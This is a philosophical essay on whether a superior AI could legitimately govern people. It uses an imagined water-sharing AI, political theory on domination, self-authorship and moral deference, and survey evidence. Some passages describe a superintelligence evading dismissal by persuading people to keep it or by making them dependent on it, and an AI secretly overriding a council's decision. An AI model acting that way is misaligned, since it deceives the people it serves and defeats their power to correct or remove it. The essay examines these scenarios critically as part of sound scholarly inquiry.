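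The republican objection is mainly about trust. If the AI decided the shares, but people worked the sluices by hand and could stop following its decisions whenever they liked, it would be in much the same position as the friend with the key. If instead the panel decided everything, but only the AI could operate the gates, the towns would seem to govern themselves while being at the AI's mercy.

The distinction isn't sharp. A company's employees could ruin its owners if they all acted together, but we wouldn't normally say that the owners had placed their trust in the employees. Simpson and Pettit's disagreement about joint power arises here too.

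### Appeal, veto and dismissal

The towns could try to regain control of the AI in several ways, including appeals to a judge. An appeal would help with mistakes a judge can identify, such as a faulty gauge reading or a share below a guaranteed minimum. But if the dispute was about reasoning no judge could follow, an appeal would face the problem Danaher raises about human review.

A veto doesn't require anyone to prove that a ruling is wrong. But blocking the AI's shares in a dry summer is useful only if the towns have other shares to replace them. People may also stop using a veto if the AI always persuades them afterwards that they were mistaken.

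Dismissing the AI takes less expertise than judging its decisions, but it takes organisation. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a people keeps a despot in power by obeying him, and can simply stop obeying. Pettit replies that people can't stop together unless they have a plan that each expects the others to follow. The four towns would need to know in advance who would turn the wheels by hand and whose figures would apply the next morning.

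They would also need people who could still do the work. One argument for keeping human institutions intact after a handoff is that the AIs may later hand decisions back. But an institution can continue to exist while its members lose their skill. Reviewing an AI's proposals wouldn't give the panel the same practice as working out shares under pressure. The panel might go on sounding competent for years after it had lost the ability to run the river, since nothing would expose the loss if the AI did well.

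The panel could stay in practice by setting the real shares one year in five. If it made 30 errors in its year and the AI made 5 in each of the other four, the average would be 10 errors a year instead of 5. That is twice as many, but even someone who cares only about results might accept the increase so that the panel could take over if the AI failed.

#### Does the power to revoke survive a large gap in ability?

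The towns could probably keep the power to dismiss the river AI, which has little knowledge beyond water and little control beyond the gates. They could also make its mandate expire each year unless they renewed it, so they could remove it without having to find a fault.

A superintelligence would be much harder to dismiss, as Sparrow expects. It might not need to resist openly, because it could persuade the towns to renew its mandate every year, or make them so dependent on its forecasts that dismissing it would ruin them. Hand-operated wheels would help only while the superintelligence had no other way to control the river or the people turning the wheels.

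A superintelligence might still step down whenever the towns asked. If it were unable even to consider refusing, Pettit might count that as a real check, though the towns would need some way to know this. If it stepped down only because it was willing to, the towns' power to dismiss it would depend on its goodwill, just as a slave's freedom to leave the house depends on a kindly owner's.

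## The view that people should author their own arrangements

Complaints about domination and inferiority are about who has power over whom. To see whether people could object to anything else, we can compare the first river basin with an imagined second one that has the same weather, the same kind of people and the same water shares. In the second basin, delegates from the four towns argued for three years, made several bad proposals and settled on shares that most people could accept. In the first, an AI worked out the same shares in an afternoon and the province imposed them. The province has since dismantled the AI, so the AI has no power over anyone, and the towns in both basins are free to change their shares next year. Do the people in the first basin lack anything this year that the people in the second have?

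Self-authorship means having made one's own values or institutions. Some people think it matters apart from whether the results are good, either because making laws improves the people who do it or because it matters in itself who made the laws. Others think that making one's own laws matters only as a way of getting good ones.

### What good government does to people

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He granted for the sake of argument that the despot would make good laws, appoint the best people and run the courts justly. He also pointed out that the despot would have to see everything to do this, which no human ruler has time for, though a superintelligence might manage it.

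Mill objected that the people would become "mentally passive". Hardly anyone thinks hard about a problem when their conclusions will have no effect, so the public would know politics only as people who have never handled a tool know carpentry. He thought their feelings would shrink as well, because people come to care about their country by doing things for it. Some intelligence would survive in private business, science and the bureaucracy. But he thought that in a reasonably advanced country, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one because it saps people's energy. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too spiritless to rebel against Tiberius.

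If Mill is right, the two basins will soon differ. When the next great drought comes, people in the second basin will have argued about water before and will know what they have to give up in a compromise, while people in the first may wait to be told what to do.

Mill considered whether a despot could prevent this by allowing a free press, elected councils and local self-government. He thought public opinion would sooner or later turn against the despot on some issue. A despot who gave way would then be a constitutional king, and one who didn't would have to crush the opposition or fight a long conflict he was bound to lose. Educating people would hasten that conflict, because people with a real education come to demand control over their own lives. But Mill was thinking of a human monarch. An AI that argued much better than any critic might win public opinion back every time, and people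 could then debate freely for centuries without changing anything.

His prediction about passivity may also be too pessimistic. People still study chess although a phone can beat the world champion. And voting every few years hardly trains anyone, so ordinary citizens of a democracy get less practice than the argument requires.

Even if Mill was right about passivity, his argument may not explain everything people value about authorship. Suppose the AI lets the towns elect a water council, which debates for months, and then secretly replaces the shares the council chose with slightly better ones. The councillors think their work has an effect, so their faculties develop just as Mill hoped. If they found out, they would surely feel cheated. They would partly resent the lie, but they might also mind that they hadn't decided the shares themselves.

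### Kant on paternal government

In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant called paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable. He meant a government that is benevolent towards its subjects but treats them as children who can't tell what is good for them. In his view, people may seek happiness in whatever way seems best to them, provided they leave others the same freedom, and nobody may force another person to be happy according to someone else's idea of happiness.

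This is a powerful objection to an AI that chooses the farmers' careers or rations their beer for their own good, even if the AI is right about what would make them happy. It is a much weaker objection to the water shares, which are about what the upstream town owes its neighbours. Kant thought a state may enforce that sort of duty. He also didn't require citizens to have actually made their laws. In the same essay, he tests a law by whether a whole people *could* agree to it, and a law written by a wise king could pass. So Kant gives people a strong claim to run their own lives and a weaker claim to write their own laws.

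### Joint authorship

Lovett and Zuehl defend the stronger claim in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in the current state of society and returns perfectly just legislation. They admit that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but they conclude that people would lose something because they would no longer jointly author their political life. The loss can't be one of equality, since everyone would be equally powerless. It probably doesn't come from coercion either, because Lovett and Zuehl doubt that an algorithm can coerce anyone.

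We are authors of our own lives when we choose our partners, jobs and homes, and most people would want to choose these for themselves even if someone else could choose better. Joint authorship is similar, but the result expresses an intention that several people share. Two housemates share an intention to paint their house blue if each aims for the two of them to do it together, their plans are compatible (say, one paints the front and the other the sides), and each is ready to do her part as long as she expects the other to do hers. If they then paint the house, both are authors of the result, although neither controlled it alone. In the same way, if many American voters in 1932 aimed to create social security together and elected Roosevelt to do so, they were joint authors of the programme that followed.

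On this account, approving of a law doesn't make you its author. Everyone on the river might love the shares the AI chose, but nobody there helped to bring them about. It also isn't enough that people would have chosen the same shares if they had been better informed. Even people who help to bring something about may not be its authors, because authorship requires decent alternatives. The labourers who built the pyramids were not their joint authors, since anyone who tried to organise a different project would have been executed.

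Lovett and Zuehl also discuss a ruler whom the people could easily remove but choose to keep. They say the people would author his being in power, but not his particular policies. By this reasoning, if the four towns could dismiss the river AI whenever they liked but kept it, they would author the arrangement but not the shares.

### A colony that is governed well

Colonial rule is a less fanciful test. Many colonial governments said they ruled for the good of their subjects, and some reformers sincerely tried to make this true. Mill himself worked for the East India Company for most of his career and accepted despotism over peoples he considered barbarous, as long as it aimed to improve them.

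Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, asks what would have been wrong with a colonial government that protected everyone's basic rights. An instrumentalist who cares only about those rights would see no difference between such a government and self-rule. Stilz expects most people to disagree, and explains this by saying that citizens are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them.

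Giving the colony's people the vote wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Stilz imagines that France overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave Libyans the same political rights as the French. France might even have held a referendum across both countries before the annexation and won it with French votes. Every individual would have had an equal vote, but the annexation still seems wrong, because the Libyans never had a separate say. In a real case, Ireland elected members to the British parliament for over a century, yet many people still regarded its independence as a just cause.

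In Stilz's own explanation, ordinary people keep a state going by obeying its laws, paying taxes and cooperating with officials. She thinks a state has a claim to rule them if it protects their basic rights and most of them affirm this cooperation. Affirmation doesn't count if it comes from fear or indoctrination, but it doesn't require agreeing with every decision. Stilz, for example, would rather make hiring decisions with her colleagues, and sometimes lose, than have a dean overrule them in favour of the candidate she preferred.

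Stilz doesn't think an unjust beginning rules this out forever. American plantation owners overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. But racial discrimination slowly declined, and 93% of voters supported statehood in a referendum in the 1950s. She thinks this removed the case for restoring independence.

A popular AI could therefore satisfy Stilz's theory more easily than Lovett and Zuehl's. She requires that people be free to form and express dissenting opinions, but not full democracy. If the AI protected these freedoms and nearly everyone on the river willingly supported its rule, the towns might meet her conditions. Lovett and Zuehl would still say that the towns hadn't authored the shares.

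It also matters which group is supposed to be the author. The philosopher David Miller warns that such theories risk turning into nationalism if they define a people by its culture, and into theories based on people's will if they define a people by whose rule its members are willing to accept. The upstream town could say that it is a people of its own, and that a basin-wide vote would be like the Franco-Libyan referendum. But the river's water has to be divided under a single set of shares, so the town can't simply leave.

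In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, Ypi argues that even benign colonialism is wrong because it denies people equal and reciprocal terms of political association. The terms can be unequal in how the association begins, how it runs, or both. Ypi draws on Kant's criticism of European trading companies, which arrived as visitors and treated the inhabitants "as nothing". She adds that an offer of association is more like a threat if one side may impose it by force, even if the association would treat everyone equally afterwards. By this standard, the province wronged the towns when it dissolved their panel without asking them, however fair the new shares were. It is much less clear whether the AI wronged them, or whether an AI could be a partner on equal terms.

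None of this implies that a lack of self-rule was the worst thing about colonialism. *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) distinguishes the fundamental wrong of colonialism from what is wrong with it *per se*, and argues that Stilz and Ypi try to explain only the latter.

The colonial comparison may be weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Colonisers usually justified their rule by claiming to be wiser than the people they ruled, which was both false and insulting, and it is hard to imagine a benign colony without some of our reaction to that insult carrying over. If an AI really is wiser, the claim is true and applies equally to everyone. People may still want to run their own affairs even when someone else would do it better, but this is less certain without the history of contempt.

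### A people's moral record

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) considers an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, acting alone or together. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by such an AI, and he uses this result to argue that all epistocracy has a deeper flaw.

Democracy is commonly defended as a means to good results and as a form of social equality. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman shows why these defences may not rule out government by a more capable AI. The AI could get better results, and because it isn't a member of society and demands no privileges, obeying it needn't place some citizens above others. Pettit's objection about domination still seems to apply.

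Donahue's own Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. The objection concerns what a people achieves together, since individuals ruled by an AI could still nurse a sick neighbour or give away a fortune. If an AI abolished slavery on taking power, those who had been enslaved would be as free as if the country had abolished it after decades of campaigning, but the citizens could not say that they had abolished it together. Much the same would be true if a few wise humans abolished it without involving anyone else, so the objection applies to epistocracy in general.

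The example also shows that people can suffer while a nation builds such a record. People remained enslaved during the decades of campaigning, and it would be grotesque to tell them that their freedom had to wait so that the nation could achieve it for itself. A people free to achieve something can also fail, and many peoples have records that include famine and conquest. One could also argue that a people achieves something moral by recognising its own injustice and handing power to a better ruler, but later generations would have little to add to that single achievement.

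### Purpose when something else does everything better

Yudkowsky raised a similar worry outside politics in "Amputation of Destiny", a 2008 blog post. It discussed the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels whose people live in comfort alongside superintelligent machines called Minds, which do most of the important work. Yudkowsky thought this made the humans minor characters in their own civilisation, even though the Minds were kind to them. He preferred to begin with a superintelligence that was not a person, so that humanity could grow up without being permanently overshadowed.

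Lovett and Zuehl's algorithm suggests this wouldn't be enough. The algorithm isn't a person either, and nobody would call it the main character, but people would still have no part in making their laws. Whether people remain authors seems to depend more on which decisions the superintelligence leaves to them than on whether it is a person.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "solved world" where technology has made human effort unnecessary. People would have no practical need to work, to exercise if a drug could keep them fit, or to study if knowledge could be put straight into the brain. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People would have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also adopt goals just so that they could pursue them, as golfers do when they accept rules that make it harder to get the ball into the hole.

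The towns could set their own water shares for the challenge of it, the way people play golf. But unlike a bad golf shot, a bad decision about shares could leave people without water, and they would suffer for the sake of a game. The AI could prevent this by correcting every serious mistake, but then the towns would only be playing at government.

Bostrom also allows for purposes that nobody has to invent, because other people or a tradition call for a particular person to do something. If your daughter wants you to speak at her wedding, a better speech from a machine won't do. Self-government is much more like that speech than like golf. If the towns want to be the ones who settle their quarrel over the river, no AI can do that for them, however good the shares it proposes.

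### One vote among millions

A common objection is that an individual voter has almost no part in authoring a country's laws. In a country of 300 million people, no single vote is likely to change the result. Estlund thinks it would be very hard to find a way for democracy to prevent people from being ruled against their will, and compares the hope of doing so to the search for the Holy Grail.

Lovett and Zuehl reply that a person can help cause an outcome that would have happened without her. Suppose 10,000 people vote on the shares and 6,000 of them support the winning plan. The plan would still have won if any one of them had not voted, but together they brought it about. Lovett and Zuehl think that the influence of the shared intention is what matters, and that this influence isn't diluted when more people share the intention. A player in a very large marching band is still an author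 of the performance. Each person needs some causal influence of her own, but it can be tiny.

Suppose two neighbours share the same intention and post the same vote, but one ballot gets lost. If voting was their only contribution, this view implies that one neighbour is an author of the plan and the other isn't, although their lives are otherwise the same. It is hard to believe that one has gained something important that the other lacks.

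The 4,000 people who voted against the plan are not its authors, and Lovett and Zuehl accept this. They point out that people who lose one vote may have won earlier ones, and may share in broader decisions, such as having a public health service at all, even if they disagree about its budget. But a group that always loses gets little from self-government. If the three lower towns always outvoted the upstream town, the AI wouldn't take much authorship from it.

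Lovett (2020) argues that voters in real democracies don't achieve this kind of autonomy if they are as ignorant, irrational and easily led as many political scientists believe. That would be a reason to inform voters better, but it would also weaken the complaint against an AI that replaced the elections we have now.

### Inherited laws

People already live under laws that they mostly didn't write. Someone born into an old democracy inherits its constitution, just as she inherits her language and much of her moral outlook. If inheriting these doesn't make her life worse, it is unclear why receiving laws from an AI would.

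Lovett and Zuehl partly accept the comparison. They think a constitution that is very hard to change reduces self-government, even if it is good. But people can also make what they inherit their own. Couples usually start a marriage with expectations from their culture, then keep some and change others. The towns in the first basin could do the same next year by reviewing the AI's shares and deciding whether to keep them. What they lacked at the start would then matter much less.

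An AI that kept ruling would give them no such chance. Even an AI that invited people to revise its laws might leave them little to decide, if it could show that every change would make things worse. Lovett and Zuehl hold that to author their arrangements, people need several options that they themselves regard as decent and importantly different. People who had learned that only one option was any good might have little choice, even if they ratified it every year.

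### What is authorship worth?

Suppose the water shares chosen by the towns would lead to 40 more deaths over a decade of drought than the shares chosen by the AI. Could anyone tell the families of those 40 people that self-government justified the deaths? Lechterman says it is unclear how much weight to give people's interest in seeing the social world as their own work, and that many might give it up for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

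One reply is that we already accept such harms in private life. Adults may choose their own spouses and careers, even though some will be miserable and a wise adviser might have prevented it. But they mostly take that risk for themselves, while the people who die in the drought may have voted for the AI or been too young to vote. *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) makes a related point about states. It accepts that others shouldn't interfere with some of an individual's bad choices, but denies that this protection covers violating someone else's rights.

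Defenders of self-government mostly accept limits like this. Mill allowed a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided the dictator used it to remove obstacles to freedom. Lovett and Zuehl accept that self-government might have no value when people use it to make bad enough decisions. Stilz gives basic justice priority over self-rule. If independence would bring a repressive government to power, she thinks foreign rule can be provisionally legitimate while the people develop the capacity to govern themselves.

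Stilz adds that a coloniser must not judge whether its own subjects are ready to govern well, and that ideally an impartial international body would decide. The same rule seems sensible for an AI that takes over in an emergency. But a far more capable intelligence might judge people's readiness better than any human body could. The towns may take power back too early if they judge this themselves, but they may never get it back if they leave the decision to the AI.

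## Can people adopt values on a wiser adviser's word?

Nobody can force a person to hold a value, as Kant pointed out, but people might take one on trust. If a chemist tells the four towns that their wells contain arsenic, the townspeople should believe her even if they can't follow the test. If a wise AI tells them that the marshes at the river's mouth matter more than the orchards upstream, can they take its word for that too?

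People who adopted values on a wiser adviser's word would be practising moral deference, which means accepting a moral view because a trusted source holds it, without understanding the reasons. If people can adopt values this way, a superior intelligence could give them better ones without needing to impose them. Otherwise, it could at most help people work out values for themselves.

### The vegetarian who can't say why

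Sarah McGrath discussed the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), and gives an example in Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Are there moral experts?* A man has looked at all the available information about factory farming and thinks that eating meat is fine. His wife tells him it is immoral, so he believes her, stops eating meat, and tells anyone who asks that his wife said it was wrong. This seems odd, although it wouldn't seem odd if he turned left because his wife told him to and she had a better sense of direction.

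McGrath calls this deference pure because the wife has no facts that her husband lacks. A student who accepts a historian's view about which Nazi was the worst relies on the historian's knowledge of what each of them did, so that deference is impure. Much of the towns' deference to the AI would also be impure. If it told them that draining the marshes would be wrong and they believed it because it knew more about fish, they would be relying on its knowledge of biology. The puzzle is about the questions that remain once everyone has the same facts.

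If there were no moral facts, the oddity would be easy to explain. Moral views might be like tastes, and it makes no sense to start liking a dish because someone told you it was good. McGrath, however, believes that moral questions have correct answers. She thinks people can gain moral knowledge by deferring, and she sees nothing wrong with this in principle. But in a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) says that someone like the husband can't give reasons for his view, as we generally expect people with moral views to do, and can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

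He also has trouble knowing that his wife is the better judge. He can check her sense of direction by seeing whether they arrive, but he has to assess her moral record using his own moral views. McGrath argues that we therefore tend to think people have unusually good moral judgment when they mostly agree with us. Trust is still possible, since someone who has agreed with you on ninety questions may deserve a hearing on the next. But an AI with much better values than ours might disagree with us so often that we would think it was a worse judge. Adelstein, who wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, accepts that people might not believe them about ethics.

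### Knowing and understanding

Alison Hills took a harder line in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), arguing that adults have strong reasons to think about moral questions for themselves. Her explanation, which Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, restates, is that moral knowledge differs from moral understanding. If eating meat is wrong, the husband may know that it is. To understand why, he would need to be able to do six things:

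- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain this in his own words;
- conclude that it is wrong when he is given only the reasons, such as facts about how the animals suffer;
- draw the right conclusion from the reasons in a similar case, such as wearing leather;
- give the right reasons when he is told only that eating meat is wrong;
- give the right reasons in the similar case when he is told only the conclusion.

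Being told something can give a person knowledge, but rarely abilities, which take practice. For example, it is hard to learn to swim from an explanation. So the husband has to ask his wife again when someone offers him oysters.

Hills also thinks his abstinence lacks moral worth, meaning that he isn't doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it only because someone told him it was right. This shopkeeper's motives may be good, but he isn't responding to whatever makes it right.

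Julia Markovits disagrees. She argues that a doctor's advice to take a medicine gives me a good reason to take it, so when I follow that advice I seem to be doing the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that the doctor is responding to evidence about the drug while I am responding only to the doctor, and that Markovits may not be able to account for this difference. The reply seems correct, but it doesn't show that the difference matters very much, since the animals are no worse off if the husband stopped eating them on his wife's advice rather than on his own judgment.

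The missing abilities are a more practical problem. A town that has learned only that marshes matter more than orchards can't tell whether marshes also matter more than a hospital. The town must go back to the AI with each new question, and it may not notice if the answers get worse.

Hills accepts that some people should sometimes defer to others on moral questions. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. He should sometimes take women's word that something is sexist when he can't see their reasons. Hills compares such people to drinkers who shouldn't copy a temperate person's single glass of wine, because they wouldn't stop at one. Compared with a superintelligence, nearly all of us might be in Peter's position. Hills's view would then allow a great deal of deference, though deferring would still fall short of the ideal.

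Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, similarly allows that deferring might almost always be the right choice when finding out for oneself would be very burdensome, and still be second best. According to Hills, Howell's reason is that the husband's new belief may have no connection to his feelings, motives or the rest of his moral outlook, and virtue requires these to fit together. Hills replies that they might fit together later, and that a true belief is a good place to start.

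### Deferring to avoid doing wrong

*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) is the best-known defence of moral deference. According to the abstract of *Moral Deference*, Enoch argues that we must minimise our risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert.

Suppose the husband looks back on 20 moral disagreements with his wife and concludes that she was right in 16 of them. If that record is a fair guide, he has an 80% chance of doing wrong by trusting his own judgment and eating meat. If he abstains and she is wrong, he has only missed some meals he would have enjoyed. It would be hard to justify taking the larger risk, which falls on the animals, so that he could make up his own mind.

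The marshes are a harder case because either choice could wrong someone. If the towns flood the orchards on the AI's advice and the AI is mistaken, they will have ruined the orchard owners for nothing. The argument for deferring then depends much more on how reliable the AI is, which raises McGrath's problem again. Even the husband's figure of 16 includes only the cases in which he eventually came to agree with his wife.

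Enoch accepts that there is something "fishy" about moral deference. He explains this by saying that the emotions that usually accompany moral judgments are about particular things, not rightness as such. We want people to be moved by the suffering of animals, but the husband is moved only by the thought that he might be doing wrong. On this view he is right to defer, but it is troubling that he feels so little for the animals.

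*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that deference itself is not the problem. In one example, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. This is disturbing because he didn't already know the answer. But people often take moral advice and nobody minds. An engaged couple might ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents to pay more for the wedding, because they worry that their own interests are affecting their judgment. Some people are also better at recognising unfairness, just as some doctors are better at reading X-rays.

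Sliwa's point about bias gives the towns a good reason to listen to the AI, which, unlike them, has no stake in whether long use of the river should count. But the couple already care about fairness and want help applying it, whereas the towns might be asked to accept a value that is new to them. Sliwa, however, doubts there is a sharp line between learning to apply a norm and accepting a new one.

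Despite their disagreements, these philosophers all allow that people can acquire true moral beliefs on someone else's word, and none of them claims that this is enough for understanding. A superior intelligence could therefore pass on its conclusions much more easily than its understanding of why they are right. It could help people gain that understanding by giving reasons and letting them practise on new cases, but only if they can follow those reasons.

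### How people rate moral advice from AI

Whether people *should* defer to AIs about ethics is a separate question from whether they do. In several studies, people have rated AI moral advice favorably.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4, without revealing the source. The participants rated the AI's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the source, the participants did better than chance, perhaps partly because the AI's answers were better.

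*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave on the same dilemmas in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. The 900 American participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Both studies are good evidence that people don't find AI moral reasoning obviously defective. They are weaker evidence that people would defer to it, because readers can admire advice and still ignore it. The participants also read explanations, so they could judge the reasoning for themselves, whereas the husband had only his wife's verdict.

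People may also be more willing to let an AI apply moral rules than to let it choose them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) notes that people generally regard AI as ill-suited to moral decisions, which they think require a human mind capable of compassion. But it argues that they prefer AIs to humans for checking whether others comply with moral standards.

### When the verdict is unwelcome

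A wiser adviser is most useful when it tells people something they don't already think. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) tested whether people accept AI verdicts mainly when these suit their politics. In three experiments, a total of 804 participants were told about reliable AI systems that had spotted a suspicious pattern in someone's decisions. In one scenario, a loan manager was unusually likely to reject same-sex couples, which fits liberal concerns. In another, a judge ruled against companies in pollution cases unusually often, which fits conservative ones. In the first two experiments, participants said whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI and whether it was being fair.

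Participants were more willing to act on verdicts that matched their politics, even after the researchers accounted for their general attitudes to AI. In the first experiment, the estimates imply that people one standard deviation to the left of the average participant were about 0.9 standard deviations less willing to act on conservative-friendly verdicts than on liberal-friendly ones. For people one standard deviation to the right, the gap was only about 0.3. The gap didn't reverse, perhaps because the sample leaned left and even this group was only slightly right of centre. Liu and Moore had expected conservatives to show the stronger effect, but liberals did.

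The effect on trust and fairness was clear only in the second experiment. Average willingness to investigate was about 3.9 out of 5 in both experiments. So politics changed how readily people accepted the AI's verdicts, but most were still fairly willing to act on them.

This may be rational. If McGrath is right, we have few ways to assess a moral adviser except by comparing its judgments with our own, so an unwelcome verdict is some evidence against the adviser. But the AIs in these scenarios were reporting statistical patterns, and a pattern in loan decisions is just as real when it is unwelcome. If people discount even these findings, they will probably give even less weight to a bare claim about what matters.

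People might defer more readily when they have no firm view of their own. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, a post by the researchers who ran a 2026 study, describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. Most people rate the refusal as neither good nor bad. In the first experiment, participants saw a manager's judgment of the employee, and whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

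In the second experiment, participants saw an AI and a human evaluator disagree about the refusal. They preferred the AI only when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. When the positions were reversed, they showed no clear preference, so uncertainty alone evidently doesn't make people defer to AIs. The researchers suggest that an approving human may seem to endorse retaliation, while an approving AI may seem to apply a rule, but they didn't test this.

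### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people ask AIs for moral verdicts without a researcher's prompting. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic.

They call a value judgment distorted when it is inauthentic, meaning that it doesn't reflect the person's own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, which arises when users hand moral judgments to the AI. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale:

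| Level | What happens in the conversation | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The AI helps the user clarify their own values | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks what the AI thinks about values | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | About 1 in 2,100 |

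The frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 of them. The model's ratings are approximate. On a test set, more than 95% were within one level of a human's, which is a generous standard on a four-level scale.

In the moderate and severe cases, users most often wanted a verdict on someone in their lives or on their own behaviour, asking questions such as "am I wrong". Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users rarely pushed back. Anthropic stresses that users gave up their judgment voluntarily and Claude went along with it, rather than overriding them.

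Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment in the main sample. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because they could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. They did find users who regretted sending AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives. One typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Regretting the messages doesn't show that these users had adopted the AI's values.

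The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments got better ratings than average. Those with signs that a distorted judgment had actually occurred got ratings well below average, but we would expect this because the signs often included expressions of regret. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them what they valued.

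The study's definition also takes a side in the philosophical dispute. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their own values, so they count handing over a moral judgment as a risk even if the verdict is correct. They accept that deference isn't always harmful. Enoch could add that some of these users, such as someone who had come to see a partner's cruelty as normal, may have been right to defer. The figures measure how often people seek moral verdicts from Claude, but not how often they would have judged better alone.

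### Would people ignore a wiser adviser or obey it?

Liu and Moore's experiments give some support to the prediction that people would ignore an AI's moral findings whenever they disliked them. The Claude conversations give some support to another prediction, that people would defer far too readily.

The predictions are compatible because they can apply to different situations. Liu and Moore chose politically charged topics that many people already had opinions about. The Claude users had chosen to ask about their own lives, often while in distress. The same person could dismiss an AI's view of environmental law and still ask it whether to forgive her sister.

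But much of the apparent deference in the conversations may be agreement. Someone who describes a partner's faults at length and then asks "am I wrong" may be hoping for a particular answer. If the AI gives it, she hasn't changed her values on its word, and her high rating may only show that she liked being told she was right. The clearest evidence of deference would be people adopting a moral view they had rejected, only because the AI said so, and still holding it months later. None of these studies tested for that. Experiments in which an AI argues people out of their opinions don't test it either, because the AI gives those people reasons.

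For now, the first prediction is better supported where a verdict would require people to give up something they already value. If the river AI announced that long use gives a town no special claim to water, the lower towns would probably praise its wisdom and the upstream town would probably question its training. Residents who had never considered the question might accept the AI's view, but they couldn't defend it to their neighbours.

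## Do people want AI to decide for them?

Someone who accepts an AI's judgment about right and wrong can still decide what to do about it, but would have much less choice living under an AI's rule. People might therefore believe that an AI would govern better than their politicians and still not want it to govern.

For the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. It found in 2026 that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them. So at most about one in ten of those who thought AI could make better decisions chose to have it decide for their community.

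The difference between the questions may explain part of this gap. Someone might prefer an AI to her member of parliament and still want to settle the opening hours of the local park with her neighbours. Few participants wanted a human to decide for them either (8.4%). The most popular answer, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they make the decision themselves.

Other questions in the survey described AI doing more or less of the work:

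| What the AI would do | Share in favour |
| --- | --- |
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Apply existing rules to reach a quick answer, in place of a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
| Write people's arguments for them | 30.6% |
| Represent people's arguments | 26.6% |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| Attend a meeting in someone's place | 9.5% |
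| Decide community matters on people's behalf | 3.7% |

Support tends to fall as the AI takes over more of the decision, but the questions offered different alternatives, so the shares aren't strictly comparable. In the second row, where the alternative was a long meeting, a third of participants preferred the AI. People who say they want to decide for themselves may not be thinking about the time it takes. They may also doubt that a meeting would achieve anything, since 48.7% said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. The 3.7% figure probably understates how many people would put up with an AI that spared them the work, at least if it only applied rules that people had made.

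### Supposing that AI is more accurate

Some questions asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, which is closer to the case of a superior intelligence. Even so, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

Most participants seem to agree with Estlund that being correct doesn't make someone boss. But people can't set aside their doubts on request, and a participant who has agreed to assume that AI is accurate may still be thinking of a chatbot that gave her the wrong train times. It is also unclear what accuracy means for a rule about whose orchards go dry, since such a rule, unlike a river flow forecast, doesn't predict anything. Some participants may have rejected the assumption, while others may have accepted it and thought it irrelevant.

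About a third of participants didn't say "never" to AI deciding the rules. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, reports that 28% thought an AI should set aside existing rules or overrule the authorities when it works out that this would lead to a better result. So around three in ten participants may be open to giving AI real authority, a much larger share than 3.7%.

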